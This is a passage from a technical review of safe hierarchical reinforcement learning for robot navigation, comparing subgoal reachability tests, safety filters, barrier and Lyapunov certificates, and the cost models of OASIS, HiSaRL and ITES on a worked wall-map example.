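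Zhang and colleagues also assume that the subgoal policy's reward for an interval depends only on where the robot starts and ends. A safety cost that depends on the path between those points breaks this assumption, so a designer could not add that cost to the reward and keep the bound.

### Errors near thin walls and early in training

The adjacency estimate can be wrong even if the theorem's conditions hold. In the robot tasks, HRAC used cells of 1 by 1 in mazes 20 or 24 units across. Suppose the same cells cover the wall map, and the wall passes through the middle of a cell running from y = 1.5 to y = 2.5. Once the robot has driven from the start to A within ten steps, the table marks the whole cell as reachable, including (0, 2.3) on the far side, which is 14 steps away. Smaller cells would reduce this error, but the robot would need more journeys to fill the larger table.

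The adjacency network adds its own error. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but two points on either side of a thin wall have nearly the same coordinates and need very different embeddings. An earlier method took its training pairs straight from recorded journeys, where points on opposite sides of a wall seldom occur together, so the network had few examples showing that they are far apart. To address this, HRAC draws pairs evenly from all the cells it has explored. In a small grid world with a wall, after 20,000 random steps, its map of distances looked clearly better than the earlier method's. This visual comparison covers only one layout and does not measure the error rate near walls.

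At the start of training, most errors in the table are false rejections. A controller that covers 0.15 metres a step travels 1.5 metres in an interval, so the entry for the start and C stays at 0 even though a competent controller could reach C in eight steps. The adjacency loss then pushes the policy away from C, the one subgoal that leads safely round the wall. The entry changes to 1 once the robot makes the trip within one interval. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals* argues that the table becomes accurate after enough journeys by different policies, but does not say how many.

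False acceptances can occur at the same time. The network learns only from places that the robot has visited. Until the robot has been behind the wall, the network's output for B is estimated from nearby points, most of which are in front of the wall. To reduce this problem, HRAC begins with 50,000 steps of random movement, which is a risk for a physical robot, and then updates the network every 50,000 steps.

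A single adjacency network also gives the same distance between two places in both directions, which is wrong for a ledge that the robot can drop off but not climb. One suggested fix is to use two networks, one for the starting point and one for the destination.

HRAC scored about as well with these errors as it did with a perfect table taken directly from the simulator. But a policy can recover from an occasional subgoal behind a wall and still earn a high return, so this result does not show how often the errors sent the robot into a wall.

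### Ending the episode at a missed subgoal

*Strict Subgoal Execution*, the 2025 method of Hwang and colleagues, returns to testing by trial but makes a miss much more expensive. It also drops the fixed interval. The subgoal policy picks any point on the map, a planner finds a route to it through a grid of waypoints, and the controller follows the waypoints until the robot arrives or the attempt fails. One sign of failure is 500 steps without movement. An attempt can therefore produce three kinds of record:

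| Record | Subgoal stored | Reward stored | What follows in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The chosen subgoal | Everything earned up to arrival | The episode continues |
| Stop-on-failure | The chosen subgoal | 0 | The episode ends |
| Partial success | The last waypoint reached | Everything earned up to that waypoint | The episode continues from the waypoint |

Suppose the robot heads for B by way of C and gets stuck at the end of the wall. The agent stores B with no reward and no future return, and stores C as a success. The critic learns that the robot can reach C but not B.

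Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks, seven with a four-legged robot in mazes and two with a robot arm, and compared it with seven earlier agents, including HIRO and HRAC. The method had the highest success rates overall. In a maze where the robot must fetch a key before going to its goal, it reached a 60% success rate after 1,658 episodes, while the two strongest competitors, BEAG and NGTE, never did. In a simpler maze with a narrow passage, it needed 432 episodes to reach that rate, about as many as BEAG (425) and fewer than NGTE (726). The gains appear mainly in tasks with several stages. HIRO and HRAC made little progress on most of these mazes, which suggests that keeping subgoals close is not enough when reward is rare and the agent also has to find the goal.

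The stop-on-failure record also causes the excessive caution that the paper warns about, since one bad attempt at B counts against B even if a better controller could reach it later. To remedy this, the paper adds an exploration policy that chooses equally often between the final goal, the subgoal that currently looks best and a rarely visited place. This policy makes all the choices at first, and its share then falls to between 10% and 20%. It retries places that the main policy no longer chooses, but every attempt exposes the robot to the same obstacle again.

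The planner also learns from failures. It multiplies the length of each link between waypoints by

max(1, c · ρ)

where ρ is the share of failed episodes in the area around the link's end and c is a constant, 5 in most of the tasks. With c = 5, an area where 40% of episodes fail looks twice as far away, but one where 20% fail looks no further than open floor. That threshold may suit a simulated robot that can start again after every fall. It would be high for a robot among people, and a robot that passes through a hazard zone without getting stuck does not count as a failure at all.

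### The reach test on the wall map

Suppose that an agent had a perfect estimate of distance in steps, with none of the errors above. On the wall map, the test would give these results:

| Leg | Shortest path (metres) | Steps needed | Within 10 steps? | Cost of the leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 1.8 | 4 | Yes | 7 |
| Start to B | 6.8 | 14 | No | 7, from pressing against the wall |
| Start to C | 3.65 | 8 | Yes | 0 |
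| C to D | 2.53 | 6 | Yes | 1 |

The test correctly rejects B, but it passes A, which is the easiest of the four to reach and has as high a cost as B. Rejecting B may even make an agent rewarded for progress more likely to choose A, since A is then its best remaining option.

Subgoals must still be reachable for a safety check on them to be meaningful. Subgoal B is a safe place to stand, and a classifier that examined only its position would approve it, but the robot never gets there. (An unreachable subgoal across open floor does no harm, since the robot just travels part of the way.) When a subgoal is within reach, checking its position at least checks where the robot will be at the end of the interval.

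Distance in steps doesn't distinguish a step beside a wall from a step across open floor, so the path's cost has to be measured separately. From C to D, the straight path and the slightly wider path round the end of the wall both take six steps, but the straight path has a cost of 1 and the wider one has a cost of 0.

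## Is a safe low-level controller enough?

A safe low-level controller can, in principle, be enough to prevent collisions. Only motor actions move the robot, so a component that checks every action before the robot executes it could make any subgoal harmless, though the robot might then never arrive. In practice, these checks depend on assumptions that often fail. In the most direct test so far, the same constrained controller collided less often when a learned policy chose its targets.

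### The case for a perfect filter

A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors. It passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. If the controller proposes action a, the filter executes the action u that minimises

||u − a||² subject to the next state being in S

where S is a set of safe states with a special property: from every state in S, at least one available action leads to another state in S. If the robot starts in S, its first action keeps it there, and so does every later one. The subgoal appears nowhere in this argument, so the conclusion holds even for a subgoal policy that picks points at random or inside walls.

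S has to be smaller than the set of collision-free states. A robot 10 centimetres from a wall and approaching it at 1 metre per second has not hit anything yet. But if it needs 18 centimetres to stop, it will hit the wall, so that state can't belong to S.

On the wall map, the robot has no momentum, so S can be everything outside the hazard zone. A filter then reduces the cost of all four legs to zero. On the leg from C to D, the robot's third step would have ended 0.13 metres from the end of the wall. The filter moves that step to about (3.4, 2.0), and the robot still reaches D in six steps. On the way to A or B, the filter halts the robot at (0, 1.6), as the penalty on the controller did.

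The argument holds only if the filter has an accurate model of the robot's dynamics, because it must predict where each action leads. The filter also needs the location of every obstacle, including any that the sensors can't currently detect, and a safe action must exist at every step. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* that the earlier methods able to avoid all violations required known dynamics and an initial safe controller, which they call a strong requirement.

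If the filter sometimes fails, the choice of subgoal matters again because it affects how often the robot relies on the filter. Suppose each intervention has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. An episode of 100 subgoals like A, with seven interventions each, then has about a 50% chance of at least one failure. If the subgoals need only ten interventions in the whole episode, the chance is about 1%.

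### What does Safe HIRO constrain?

Safe HIRO adds such a component to a two-level learning agent. Schmoeller da Roza, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* as a safety layer that modifies the low-level policy. Several of them worked at Fraunhofer IKS, which states in a one-page product description, *Safety Layer for Learning-based Controllers*, that its own layer changes only unsafe actions, so performance in safe regions does not suffer.

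In simulation, their agent stayed in the safe region and lost less performance than a constrained flat policy did. That comparison supports using a hierarchy but does not show whether safer subgoals would have helped further.

Later accounts of Safe HIRO's subgoal policy differ. The survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent, almost certainly Safe HIRO, whose subgoal policy is trained to avoid triggering the agent's safety layer. Gorbov and colleagues class Safe HIRO as a method without safe subgoals.

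The abstract of the 2022 paper mentions only the constraint on the low-level policy. The same group's follow-up, *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also places the constraint optimisation at the lower level. The survey is therefore the only source for the claim about fewer interventions. Both accounts could still be right, because a subgoal policy can learn to avoid interventions without an explicit test of whether a subgoal is safe.

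A working filter reduces the cost of every leg to zero, so the subgoal policy can't learn from cost which subgoals are dangerous. Training it on the number of interventions would restore that information. On the wall map, the filter would intervene seven times for A, seven for B, never for C and once between C and D, which matches the costs without a filter.

### A barrier around one obstacle

A designer needs a usable description of S to build a filter. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) name Lyapunov and barrier functions as the most commonly used certificates, which are functions that give evidence that a controller behaves as required.

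A control barrier function is a formula h that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. The controller may take an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant (unrelated to the discount factor). Far from an obstacle, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

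*OASIS*, the system in which a learned policy gives subgoals to a model predictive controller, supplies realistic numbers. Its robot has a radius of 0.25 metres and keeps a margin of 0.06. If it drives straight at a round post with a radius of 0.19, the two centres must stay at least R = 0.5 metres apart. With r as the distance between the centres, Hajizadeh and colleagues define h = r² − R². At approach speed v, h falls at a rate of 2rv, so the rule becomes

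v ≤ γ(r² − R²) / 2r

With their γ of 3.2 per second, the speed limit falls from 1.2 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre to 0.67 at 0.75 metres, 0.29 at 0.6 metres and zero at 0.5 metres.

That would be enough if the motors set the speed directly. The robot in *OASIS* controls its acceleration instead, so it cannot drop to a lower speed at once. Hajizadeh and colleagues therefore use a high-order control barrier function, which applies the rule a second time, to the quantity dh/dt + γh. The result is a limit on acceleration. For a robot that heads straight for the post at 1 metre per second, it works out as follows:

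| Distance between centres (metres) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.7 | Nothing, since its motors manage only 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | Limit its acceleration |
| 1.25 | −0.2 | Brake lightly |
| 1.0 | −1.6 | Brake firmly |
| 0.75 | −2.9 | Brake harder than its limit of 2.8 |

A robot that obeys the rule from 2 metres away slows down early and never has to brake harder than about 0.9 m/s². It would already be moving slower than 1 m/s at the distance in the last row.

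### When no permitted action exists

The situation in the last row can arise when a robot first sees the post at 0.75 metres, for instance on coming round a corner. No action within the robot's limits satisfies the barrier condition, and steering has no immediate effect on it because the robot is heading straight for the post's centre. The optimisation problem is then infeasible, meaning that it has no solution.

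Infeasibility does not always mean a crash. Here the robot is still 31 centimetres from the post and needs only 18 to stop under full braking. When the main optimisation in *OASIS* fails, the controller tries a second one that keeps the rule against overlapping an obstacle but drops the barrier condition. If that fails too, the robot brakes. Hajizadeh and colleagues note that these fallbacks lack the barrier's guarantee.

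Braking does not help if the obstacle is moving towards the robot. If an obstacle the size of the post rolls straight towards a stationary robot at 0.5 metres per second, the robot cannot reverse, because its permitted speeds run from 0 to 1.05 metres per second. Once the centres are less than about 0.88 metres apart, no input satisfies the barrier condition. The robot might still turn and drive away, but turning takes several steps, and the condition applies to the current one.

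Constraints can also conflict even when each is easy to satisfy on its own. For example, a robot may need to brake to avoid an obstacle ahead but speed up to avoid another closing in from behind.

A subgoal policy can make such conflicts more or less likely. The controller predicts 15 steps ahead, or 1.5 seconds, in which the robot travels at most about 1.6 metres. If the robot's target lies beyond a gap that two obstacles are about to close, the controller may steer into the gap before it predicts the conflict. A target to one side would have kept the robot out of the gap.

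Hajizadeh and colleagues soften most of the barrier conditions to make failures rarer. The solver can violate these conditions but incurs a large penalty, and only the acceleration condition for the current step stays strict. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the controller adjusts its commands continuously, but this controller adjusts them every 0.1 seconds. The controller predicts that every obstacle will keep its present velocity, although the simulated obstacles can change speed or direction. These compromises help explain why robots with barrier constraints still crash in the experiments.

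### Keeping the robot near its planned path

Barrier functions keep a robot away from obstacles, while a Lyapunov function can keep it near a chosen target. The Lyapunov function assigns every state a number V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. V falls at every step as the controller moves the robot toward the target. Because V never rises, a robot that starts where V is below some value C stays in that region, which is called a region of attraction. If the region contains no obstacle, the robot will not hit one on its way to the target.

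The size of the region of attraction determines whether this helps. On the wall map, a circular region around subgoal D needs a radius of at least 2.53 metres to include a robot that starts from C, but the wall is only 1 metre from D. The method therefore cannot certify the leg from C to D in one piece, even though both endpoints are safe. It needs intermediate targets with smaller circles that overlap and avoid the wall.

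*HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) builds such a chain. A planner searches a map for a path and splits it into subgoals. The controller learns only to reach a given subgoal quickly. A neural network then learns a Lyapunov function from recordings of the robot moving under that controller, so neither the controller nor this network needs the robot's equations of motion.

While the robot drives, a shield checks whether the robot is still inside the region around the last subgoal it reached or already inside the region around the next one. If the robot is in neither, the shield makes the last subgoal the target again, which should bring the robot back. This works only if V also decreases just outside the region, where the robot now is.

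The planner in HiSaRL rejects any subgoal whose region contains an obstacle. The stated reason is that a path close to a wall leaves the shield too little room to turn the robot round. Subgoal A, 0.2 metres from the wall, would fail this check unless its region were tiny. So the shield acts while the controller is driving, but it relies on the planner having already chosen suitable subgoals.

The tests were small. In one simulated room, a cleaning robot had to pass between cats, and it would hit one if it strayed more than 30 centimetres from its path. An attacker added errors to the robot's readings. The robot never strayed more than 15 centimetres unless the attacker also interfered with the Lyapunov function. With that interference, the first collision came when errors of 4 centimetres affected 60% of steps.

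On test data, up to 0.3% of recorded movements broke the Lyapunov conditions. HiSaRL offers no verifiable guarantee and covers only stationary obstacles.

The method in *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control* goes further and trains the Lyapunov function together with the controller, which rewards the controller for moving in ways that the function can describe. The planner is RRT, an algorithm that grows random branches through free space until one reaches the goal. At every step, a monitor does the following:

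1. It considers a series of possible targets along the line from one waypoint to the next.
2. For each target, it computes V at the robot's present state and looks up the radius of a circle that should contain the robot until it arrives.
3. It discards targets whose circle touches a hazard zone and picks the one with the largest remaining circle.

The monitor keeps the robot safe by moving the target and never alters a motor command. The controller was trained on an empty floor and needs no information about obstacles.

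Xiong and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, from a simple cleaning robot to a four-legged one, with 100 episodes for each robot and map size. On the largest maps, which had 128 hazard zones, 2% to 8% of episodes ended in a hazard zone and 92% to 98% ended at the goal. They also gave RRT waypoints to a controller trained to avoid hazards through a penalty in its reward. On the same maps, 44% to 98% of that controller's episodes ended in a hazard zone.

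Xiong and colleagues also trained a controller with constrained policy optimisation, which learns under a safety constraint. With this controller alone, the four-legged robot entered a hazard zone in 6% to 9% of episodes, depending on the map, but never reached the goal. When it followed RRT waypoints, it entered one in 36% to 59% of episodes. Xiong and colleagues explain that the waypoints took the robot to more places and so exposed it to more hazards. Without waypoints, the robot entered hazard zones less often largely because it did not travel far.

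Their own method was slower. On the middle-sized maps, the four-legged robot needed about 500 steps to reach the goal, compared with 242 for the penalty-trained controller with the same planner, because small circles in narrow passages make the robot move cautiously. The guarantee is also only approximate, since between 0.3% and 3% of sampled movements broke the Lyapunov conditions, depending on the robot. In some settings the car had no violations in 100 episodes, but that is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

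### The same controller with different targets

The *OASIS* experiments of Hajizadeh and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they keep the controller fixed and vary the targets. The policy chooses subgoals for the controller, much as an earlier system recommended subgoals to a robot moving among pedestrians. It picks a new subgoal at least every four control steps, or 0.4 seconds. The robot can cover only about 0.4 metres in that time, so a subgoal at the maximum distance of 1.35 metres serves more as a direction than as a place to reach.

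The policy receives a single number indicating solver failures, which is 1 if every optimisation in the last interval succeeded, 0 if any failed, and −1 at the start of an episode. This number does not identify which obstacle caused a failure, but the policy also observes the positions and velocities of nearby obstacles. The penalty in training is proportional to the share of failed optimisations.

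Each method ran on the same 500 simulated episodes, 100 in each of five scenarios. All seven controllers had the basic rule against overlapping an obstacle, and four also had barrier constraints. The collision figures include robots that left the permitted area.

| What the controller aims at | Barrier constraints | Success | Collisions | Failed optimisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | No | 59.2% | 40.8% | 5.0% |
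| Final goal | Yes | 68.4% | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| Learned subgoals | No | 59.6% | 39.6% | 3.1% |
| Learned subgoals, with penalty and feedback | No | 68.8% | 30.8% | 2.8% |
| Learned subgoals | Yes | 72.8% | 23.2% | 4.5% |
| Learned subgoals, with penalty only | Yes | 70.6% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Learned subgoals, with penalty and feedback (*OASIS*) | Yes | 77.4% | 19.2% | 3.9% |

For a robot that heads straight for the final goal, barrier constraints raise success by about 9 percentage points. Replacing the final goal with the full subgoal policy raises it by another 9. Without barrier constraints, plain learned subgoals raise success only from 59.2% to 59.6%, so a learned policy does not make up for a weaker controller. Every version keeps some collision rule in the controller, so the experiment cannot show how well safe subgoals work alone. Gorbov and colleagues' test of safety at only one level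 is more relevant to that question.

Chance accounts for part of these differences. With 500 episodes, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for each success rate and about 5.5 points for the difference between two rates. The methods faced matching episodes, so the true margins may be somewhat narrower. The 9-point gain in success of *OASIS* over the final goal is well outside the margin for a difference, as is its 12-point reduction in collisions. Plain subgoals reduce collisions by 8 points, also more than chance would readily explain, but their 4.4-point gain in success could be noise.

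The headline figures also overstate how well the learned policies with barrier constraints perform, because each policy's figure comes from the best of its three training runs. The controllers that aim at the final goal involve no training, so their figures are not inflated this way. The gain from using plain subgoals instead of the final goal is only about 3 points when averaged over the training runs.

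The effect of feedback is more consistent across runs. *OASIS* beat the penalty-only version by 5 to 8 points in all three runs, and beat plain subgoals by about 5. The penalty-only version, which has no feedback, came last every time, though three runs is a small sample.

The scenarios differ far more than the averages suggest:

| Scenario | Obstacles (static + moving) | Final goal, no barrier | Final goal, barrier | Plain subgoals, barrier | *OASIS* |
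|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static slalom | 6 + 0 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Nominal mixed | 3 + 3 | 73% | 82% | 94% | 96% |
| Noisy | 3 + 4 | 54% | 61% | 72% | 77% |
| Dense-6 | 4 + 6 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 60% |
| Dense-7 | 4 + 7 | 49% | 43% | 37% | 56% |

When nothing moved, the constrained low-level controller was enough. Given only the final goal, it steered through the narrow passages of the slalom in all 100 episodes.

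In the densest scenario, adding barrier constraints to a robot heading for the final goal lowered success from 49% to 43%. Hajizadeh and colleagues suggest that a fixed target and a short prediction horizon led the robot into places where it could no longer satisfy the constraints, and the higher rate of failed optimisations over all scenarios fits that explanation. But with 100 episodes each, the margin of error on this difference is about 14 points, so the drop may be chance. The 19-point gap between *OASIS* and plain subgoals in the same scenario is less likely to be chance. A version with penalty and feedback but no barrier constraints reached 54%, almost as high as *OASIS*.

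*OASIS* gains some of its safety by taking longer. Its successful journeys took 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for the constrained controller aiming at the final goal, and 17 of its 500 episodes ran out of time, compared with 2 for that controller. These results all come from simulation, and Hajizadeh and colleagues leave tests on a physical robot to future work.

Those 2 timeouts also show that the five scenarios rarely trapped a robot behind an obstacle. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the other half of the problem, a robot that stays safe but gets stuck. The constrained controller would also get stuck on the wall map, because its 1.5-second horizon is too short to include the route around the end of the wall, and stricter constraints would not lengthen that horizon.

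## How can a subgoal policy be trained to choose safely?

A designer can train a subgoal policy to choose safely by adding estimates of danger to its loss. The most direct example is ITES, an agent that Gorbov and colleagues built on HRAC. It scores each proposed subgoal on the reward likely to follow, whether the controller can reach it in time, whether the subgoal itself is safe, and how much cost is likely over the rest of the episode. The controller also has a safety term, and Gorbov and colleagues present the combination of safe subgoals and safe execution as what is new in their method. All the scores are learned estimates that enter the loss as soft penalties, so ITES discourages unsafe subgoals but does not rule any out.

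### Four terms in one loss

The subgoal policy minimises

L^h = −Q^h + β_adj L_adj + β_safe L_safety + λQ_c^h

Each term depends on the current state s and the proposed subgoal s_g, and the two critics, Q^h and Q_c^h, also depend on the final goal g.

- **−Q^h** rewards progress. Q^h is the estimated external return after choosing s_g, so a subgoal that leads to more reward lowers the loss. No other term draws the robot towards its final goal.
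- **β_adj L_adj** penalises subgoals that are out of reach. This is HRAC's adjacency loss, which is zero for a subgoal within k steps and grows beyond that.
- **β_safe L_safety** rewards subgoals in safe places. L_safety is −C_M(s_g, s), where C_M is the cost model's output, a number between 0 and 1. A subgoal that is certainly safe lowers the loss by the full weight β_safe, and one that is certainly hazardous doesn't lower it at all.
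- **λQ_c^h** penalises expected cost. Q_c^h is the cost critic's estimate of the cost from this decision to the end of the episode, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

The first two terms come from HRAC, and ITES adds the other two.

During training, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if the subgoal moved slightly, then adjusts the policy so that its subgoals move in the direction that lowers the loss. The environment's own cost can't provide this direction because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the hazard zone and is flat everywhere else. The algorithm therefore uses the cost model as a smooth substitute. Safe HIRO's safety layer has no such substitute, so it needs a cost that varies smoothly, for instance with the distance to a wall. Gorbov and colleagues could not train Safe HIRO on a cost that was always either 0 or 1.

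### Learning which places are safe

The cost model is a small neural network that learns from states the robot has visited. A state with a cost of 0 gets the label 1, for safe, and a state with a cost of 1 gets the label 0. (A heat map in the paper's appendix uses the opposite scale, with 1 for hazardous.) Training minimises the binary cross-entropy

−[y log C_M + (1 − y) log(1 − C_M)]

where y is the label. If the network outputs 0.9 for a safe state, the loss is 0.11. If it outputs 0.9 for a hazardous one, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the training.

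Hazardous states are usually rare in the data. If they made up 2% of it, a network that output 1 (safe) everywhere would be right 98% of the time but useless for choosing subgoals. ITES therefore trains the network on a buffer that balances safe and unsafe states. As a result, the output is no longer a true probability. With equal numbers of each label, the network outputs about 0.5 for a kind of place that is hazardous only 2% of the time, so it errs on the side of caution.

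Gorbov and colleagues treat the network's output as a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer because maximising it should move subgoals away from the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Suppose that on the wall map the network outputs 0.5 at the edge of the hazard zone, 0.4 metres from the wall, then 0.8 at 0.6 metres and 0.98 at 1 metre. The policy then scores higher by placing its subgoal 1 metre from the wall than by placing it closer. But this works only because the network is uncertain near the boundary. A perfect network would output 1 everywhere outside the zone, so the policy would gain nothing by choosing 1 metre over 0.41 metres. The designer does not set this safety margin, and it should shrink as the network improves.

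The cost model evaluates a subgoal from its position and the robot's current observation, such as range readings. It can therefore evaluate only nearby subgoals, and the adjacency loss helps by keeping subgoals close. In the maze experiments, however, the four-legged robot's observations include its coordinates, joint angles and velocities but nothing about obstacles. The cost model has to learn where the hazards are in that particular maze, so there is little reason to expect it to work in a different one.

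### Why a safe place is not enough

In Gorbov and colleagues' experiments, the cost model alone did not stop the subgoal policy from choosing safe but unreachable points such as B.

HRAC's adjacency loss is supposed to exclude B, but in the maze experiments its weight, β_adj, was only 20, while β_safe was 800. HRAC's embeddings place a subgoal that is k steps away at a distance of about 1. If embedding distance grew in proportion to steps, B would be at 1.4, and its penalty would be 20 × 0.4 = 8. Moving the subgoal from A, which is in the hazard zone, to B would therefore lower the safety term by nearly 800 and raise the adjacency term by only 8.

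This is why ITES also has a cost critic. For every interval, the agent stores the starting state, the subgoal, the total cost of the interval (C) and the state s′ at the end. The critic learns to predict

C + γQ_c^h(s′, s_g′, g)

where s_g′ is the next subgoal. An attempt at B adds 7 to this total even though B itself is safe, because the robot incurs that cost while pressing against the wall. The critic thus accounts for the journey as well as the destination.

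The multiplier follows the rule

λ ← [λ + Q_c^h − d]₊

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the usual Lagrangian update, with the critic's estimate in place of the measured cost. In this form it has no step size, so if the critic predicts a cost of 35 and the limit is 25, λ rises by 10 in a single update. The paper's lists of training settings give neither a learning rate nor a starting value for λ, so it is unclear how sharply λ reacts in practice.

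The limit d also determines when the cost critic influences the policy. While predicted cost stays below d, λ falls, and once λ reaches zero, the critic drops out of the loss. Suppose d is 25, as in the C-shaped maze. A single attempt at B has a cost of 7, well within the limit. If the policy picks B for an entire 500-step episode, the robot presses against the wall almost throughout and the cost is 497, so λ rises quickly. The cost critic therefore discourages repeated attempts at B but may not prevent an occasional one.

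The two sides of the constraint also differ slightly, because the cost critic discounts future cost while d counts every step at full value. A maze episode has 25 intervals of 20 steps. If the cost critic uses the same discount factor as the reward critic, 0.99 per interval, 28 hazardous steps spread evenly over an episode count as about 25. Q_c^h also covers only future cost, whereas *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham) uses backward value functions, which estimate the cost already incurred.

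### Imagined steps for the controller

Even if the subgoal is safe and reachable, the controller can still enter a hazard zone on the way. ITES trains the controller to avoid this with a learned world model. The controller minimises

L^l = −Q^l − β_safe^l C_M(φ(s_n), s)

where Q^l is the estimated intrinsic return, β_safe^l is the controller's own safety weight, and s_n is a state that the agent imagines as follows:

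1. The training code takes a state s and the subgoal s_g that the robot is pursuing.
2. It draws a whole number n from 1 to k − 1, all equally likely.
3. The controller picks an action and the world model predicts the state that would result. The code repeats this n times, each time starting from the last predicted state.
4. The function φ extracts the position from the final state s_n, and the cost model scores that position.

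On the leg from C to D, the robot's third step ends in the hazard zone beside the tip of the wall. With k = 10, one draw in nine gives n = 3, which reveals the problem. Training then adjusts the controller's actions in the direction that would have improved the score, moving the path further from the wall.

Gorbov and colleagues report that scoring every imagined state and adding up the results made training less stable and the agent less safe than scoring one random state. The first reason they give is exploding gradients. To find out how an early action affects a late state, training multiplies one factor for each step in between. If each step magnified a small change by 1.5, the change would grow about 8 times over 5 steps and about 2,200 times over 19, and such large values can ruin an update. The second reason is that the world model's errors accumulate, so the later states in a long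 rollout are less reliable. Scoring one random state also takes less time.

Random sampling reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. The code still has to simulate every step up to n, and full-length rollouts still occur, though less often. The average length is 10 steps in the mazes, where k is 20, and 5 steps when k is 10. Gorbov and colleagues call the sampled score an unbiased estimate of the average safety along the rollout. That is true for the imagined rollout, but if the world model is wrong about how the robot moves, the average is wrong too.

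ITES trains an ensemble of networks and averages their predictions, which cancels some of the errors. However, the safety score does not account for how much the predictions vary. When they differ widely on where the robot will be, there is little reason to trust their average.

The paper's introduction describes checking the controller's actions in imagination before the robot executes them, but the algorithm uses the world model only in training. After that, the controller's chosen actions go straight to the robot. ITES is therefore not a safety filter in the sense of the previous section, because nothing stops the trained controller from taking an unsafe action.

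Gorbov and colleagues considered adding the imagined rollouts to the subgoal policy's loss, but added them to the controller's loss because, in their experiments, the controller learned to reach subgoals faster than the subgoal policy learned to pick them. A flat policy trained with the same imagined check could use rollouts of only 10 steps, since its world model diverged over longer horizons, and the final goal was usually much further away. In the hierarchy, short rollouts are useful because they can cover most of the distance to a subgoal.

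### The wall map under each check

The table shows how each part of ITES would evaluate the four legs on the wall map if all its estimates were perfect. It assumes k = 10 and a controller that has not yet learned to avoid hazards.

| Leg | Steps needed (10 allowed) | Cost model's output for the subgoal | Cost of the interval | Hazardous states in imagined steps 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 4 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
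| Start to B | 14 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Start to C | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C to D | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The adjacency loss catches only B, and the cost model catches only A. Both miss D because the danger is on the path to it. The imagined rollouts detect this danger and lead to the better remedy, a slightly wider path to the same subgoal. The cost critic can also detect it, but can only make the subgoal policy choose a different subgoal. For A, the rollouts can at most train the controller to stop short, since no path to A avoids the hazard zone.

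The cost critic registers all three failures, but the other checks are still needed. The critic learns only from intervals in which the robot incurred cost, and it has no effect when λ is zero. Its estimates also depend on the controller, so it penalises an unreachable subgoal only as long as attempting it incurs cost. If the rollouts teach the controller to stop outside the hazard zone on its way to B, attempts at B incur no cost and the critic no longer penalises B. The robot then waits safely in front of the wall, and only the adjacency loss and the low return count against the subgoal.

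C passes every check, but so does (0, 0), where the robot already is. Only Q^h gives the robot a reason to set off.

### Weights and goal spaces set by hand

Training automatically adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, but not the weights on the other safety terms. Gorbov and colleagues chose those weights empirically and needed very different values for two groups of tasks. The first group includes the mazes and a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The second comes from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simple simulated robots drive to goals on a floor with circular hazard zones.

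| Setting | Mazes and pushing | Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on subgoal safety | 800 | 10 |
| Weight on the controller's imagined safety | 6 | 0.001 |
| Scaling of the external reward | 0.1 | 100 |
| Subgoal interval k | 20 | 10 |

The weight on subgoal safety differs by a factor of 80 between the Safety Gym tasks and the mazes, and the reward scaling widens the gap. In a Safety Gym task with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, scaling turns that reward into 100. Moving a subgoal from a certainly hazardous place to a certainly safe one lowers the loss by 10, equivalent to a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. In the mazes, the same move is equivalent to 8,000 units of unscaled reward. The tasks measure reward differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they show that neither group's settings would carry over to the other.

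The controller's weight in Safety Gym is so small that the imagined rollouts may contribute little there. The difference between a certainly hazardous imagined state and a certainly safe one changes the controller's reward only as much as being 0.001 units closer to the subgoal for one step. Unless the code rescales the intrinsic reward in a way that the paper does not list, this can hardly affect what the controller does, and the cost critic probably provides most of the protection. In the mazes, the weight of 6 is large enough to affect the controller's behavior.

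Gorbov and colleagues remove whole components in their ablations but don't vary the weights, so it is hard to know how precisely a designer must set them. Testing each new weight on a physical robot would also expose the robot to hazards.

They name the function φ, which maps states to the goal space, as a limitation. Someone has to design it for every task, which is especially difficult when the robot uses a camera, because position is not one of the numbers in an image. The choice of φ also affects safety because the cost model never receives whatever φ discards from a subgoal or an imagined state. If φ keeps only position, the cost model gives the same score to a robot that stops at D and one that passes it at full speed. In the pushing task, cost arises when the object is in the hazard zone, wherever the arm is. If φ kept only the position of the arm's tip, the cost model would not receive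 the object's position and could not detect the hazard.

### Subgoals that exist only during training

*Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) uses subgoals only during training. Its agent, SPEIS, trains a subgoal policy alongside a safe policy, which picks the motor actions and must stay within the cost limit. After training, only the safe policy is kept, and it heads directly for the final goal, so a bad subgoal can't lead the robot to a wall.

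The subgoal objective follows an earlier agent without safety costs, which Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev described in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals* (2021). For a robot at s with the final goal g, the subgoal policy looks for the s_g that minimises

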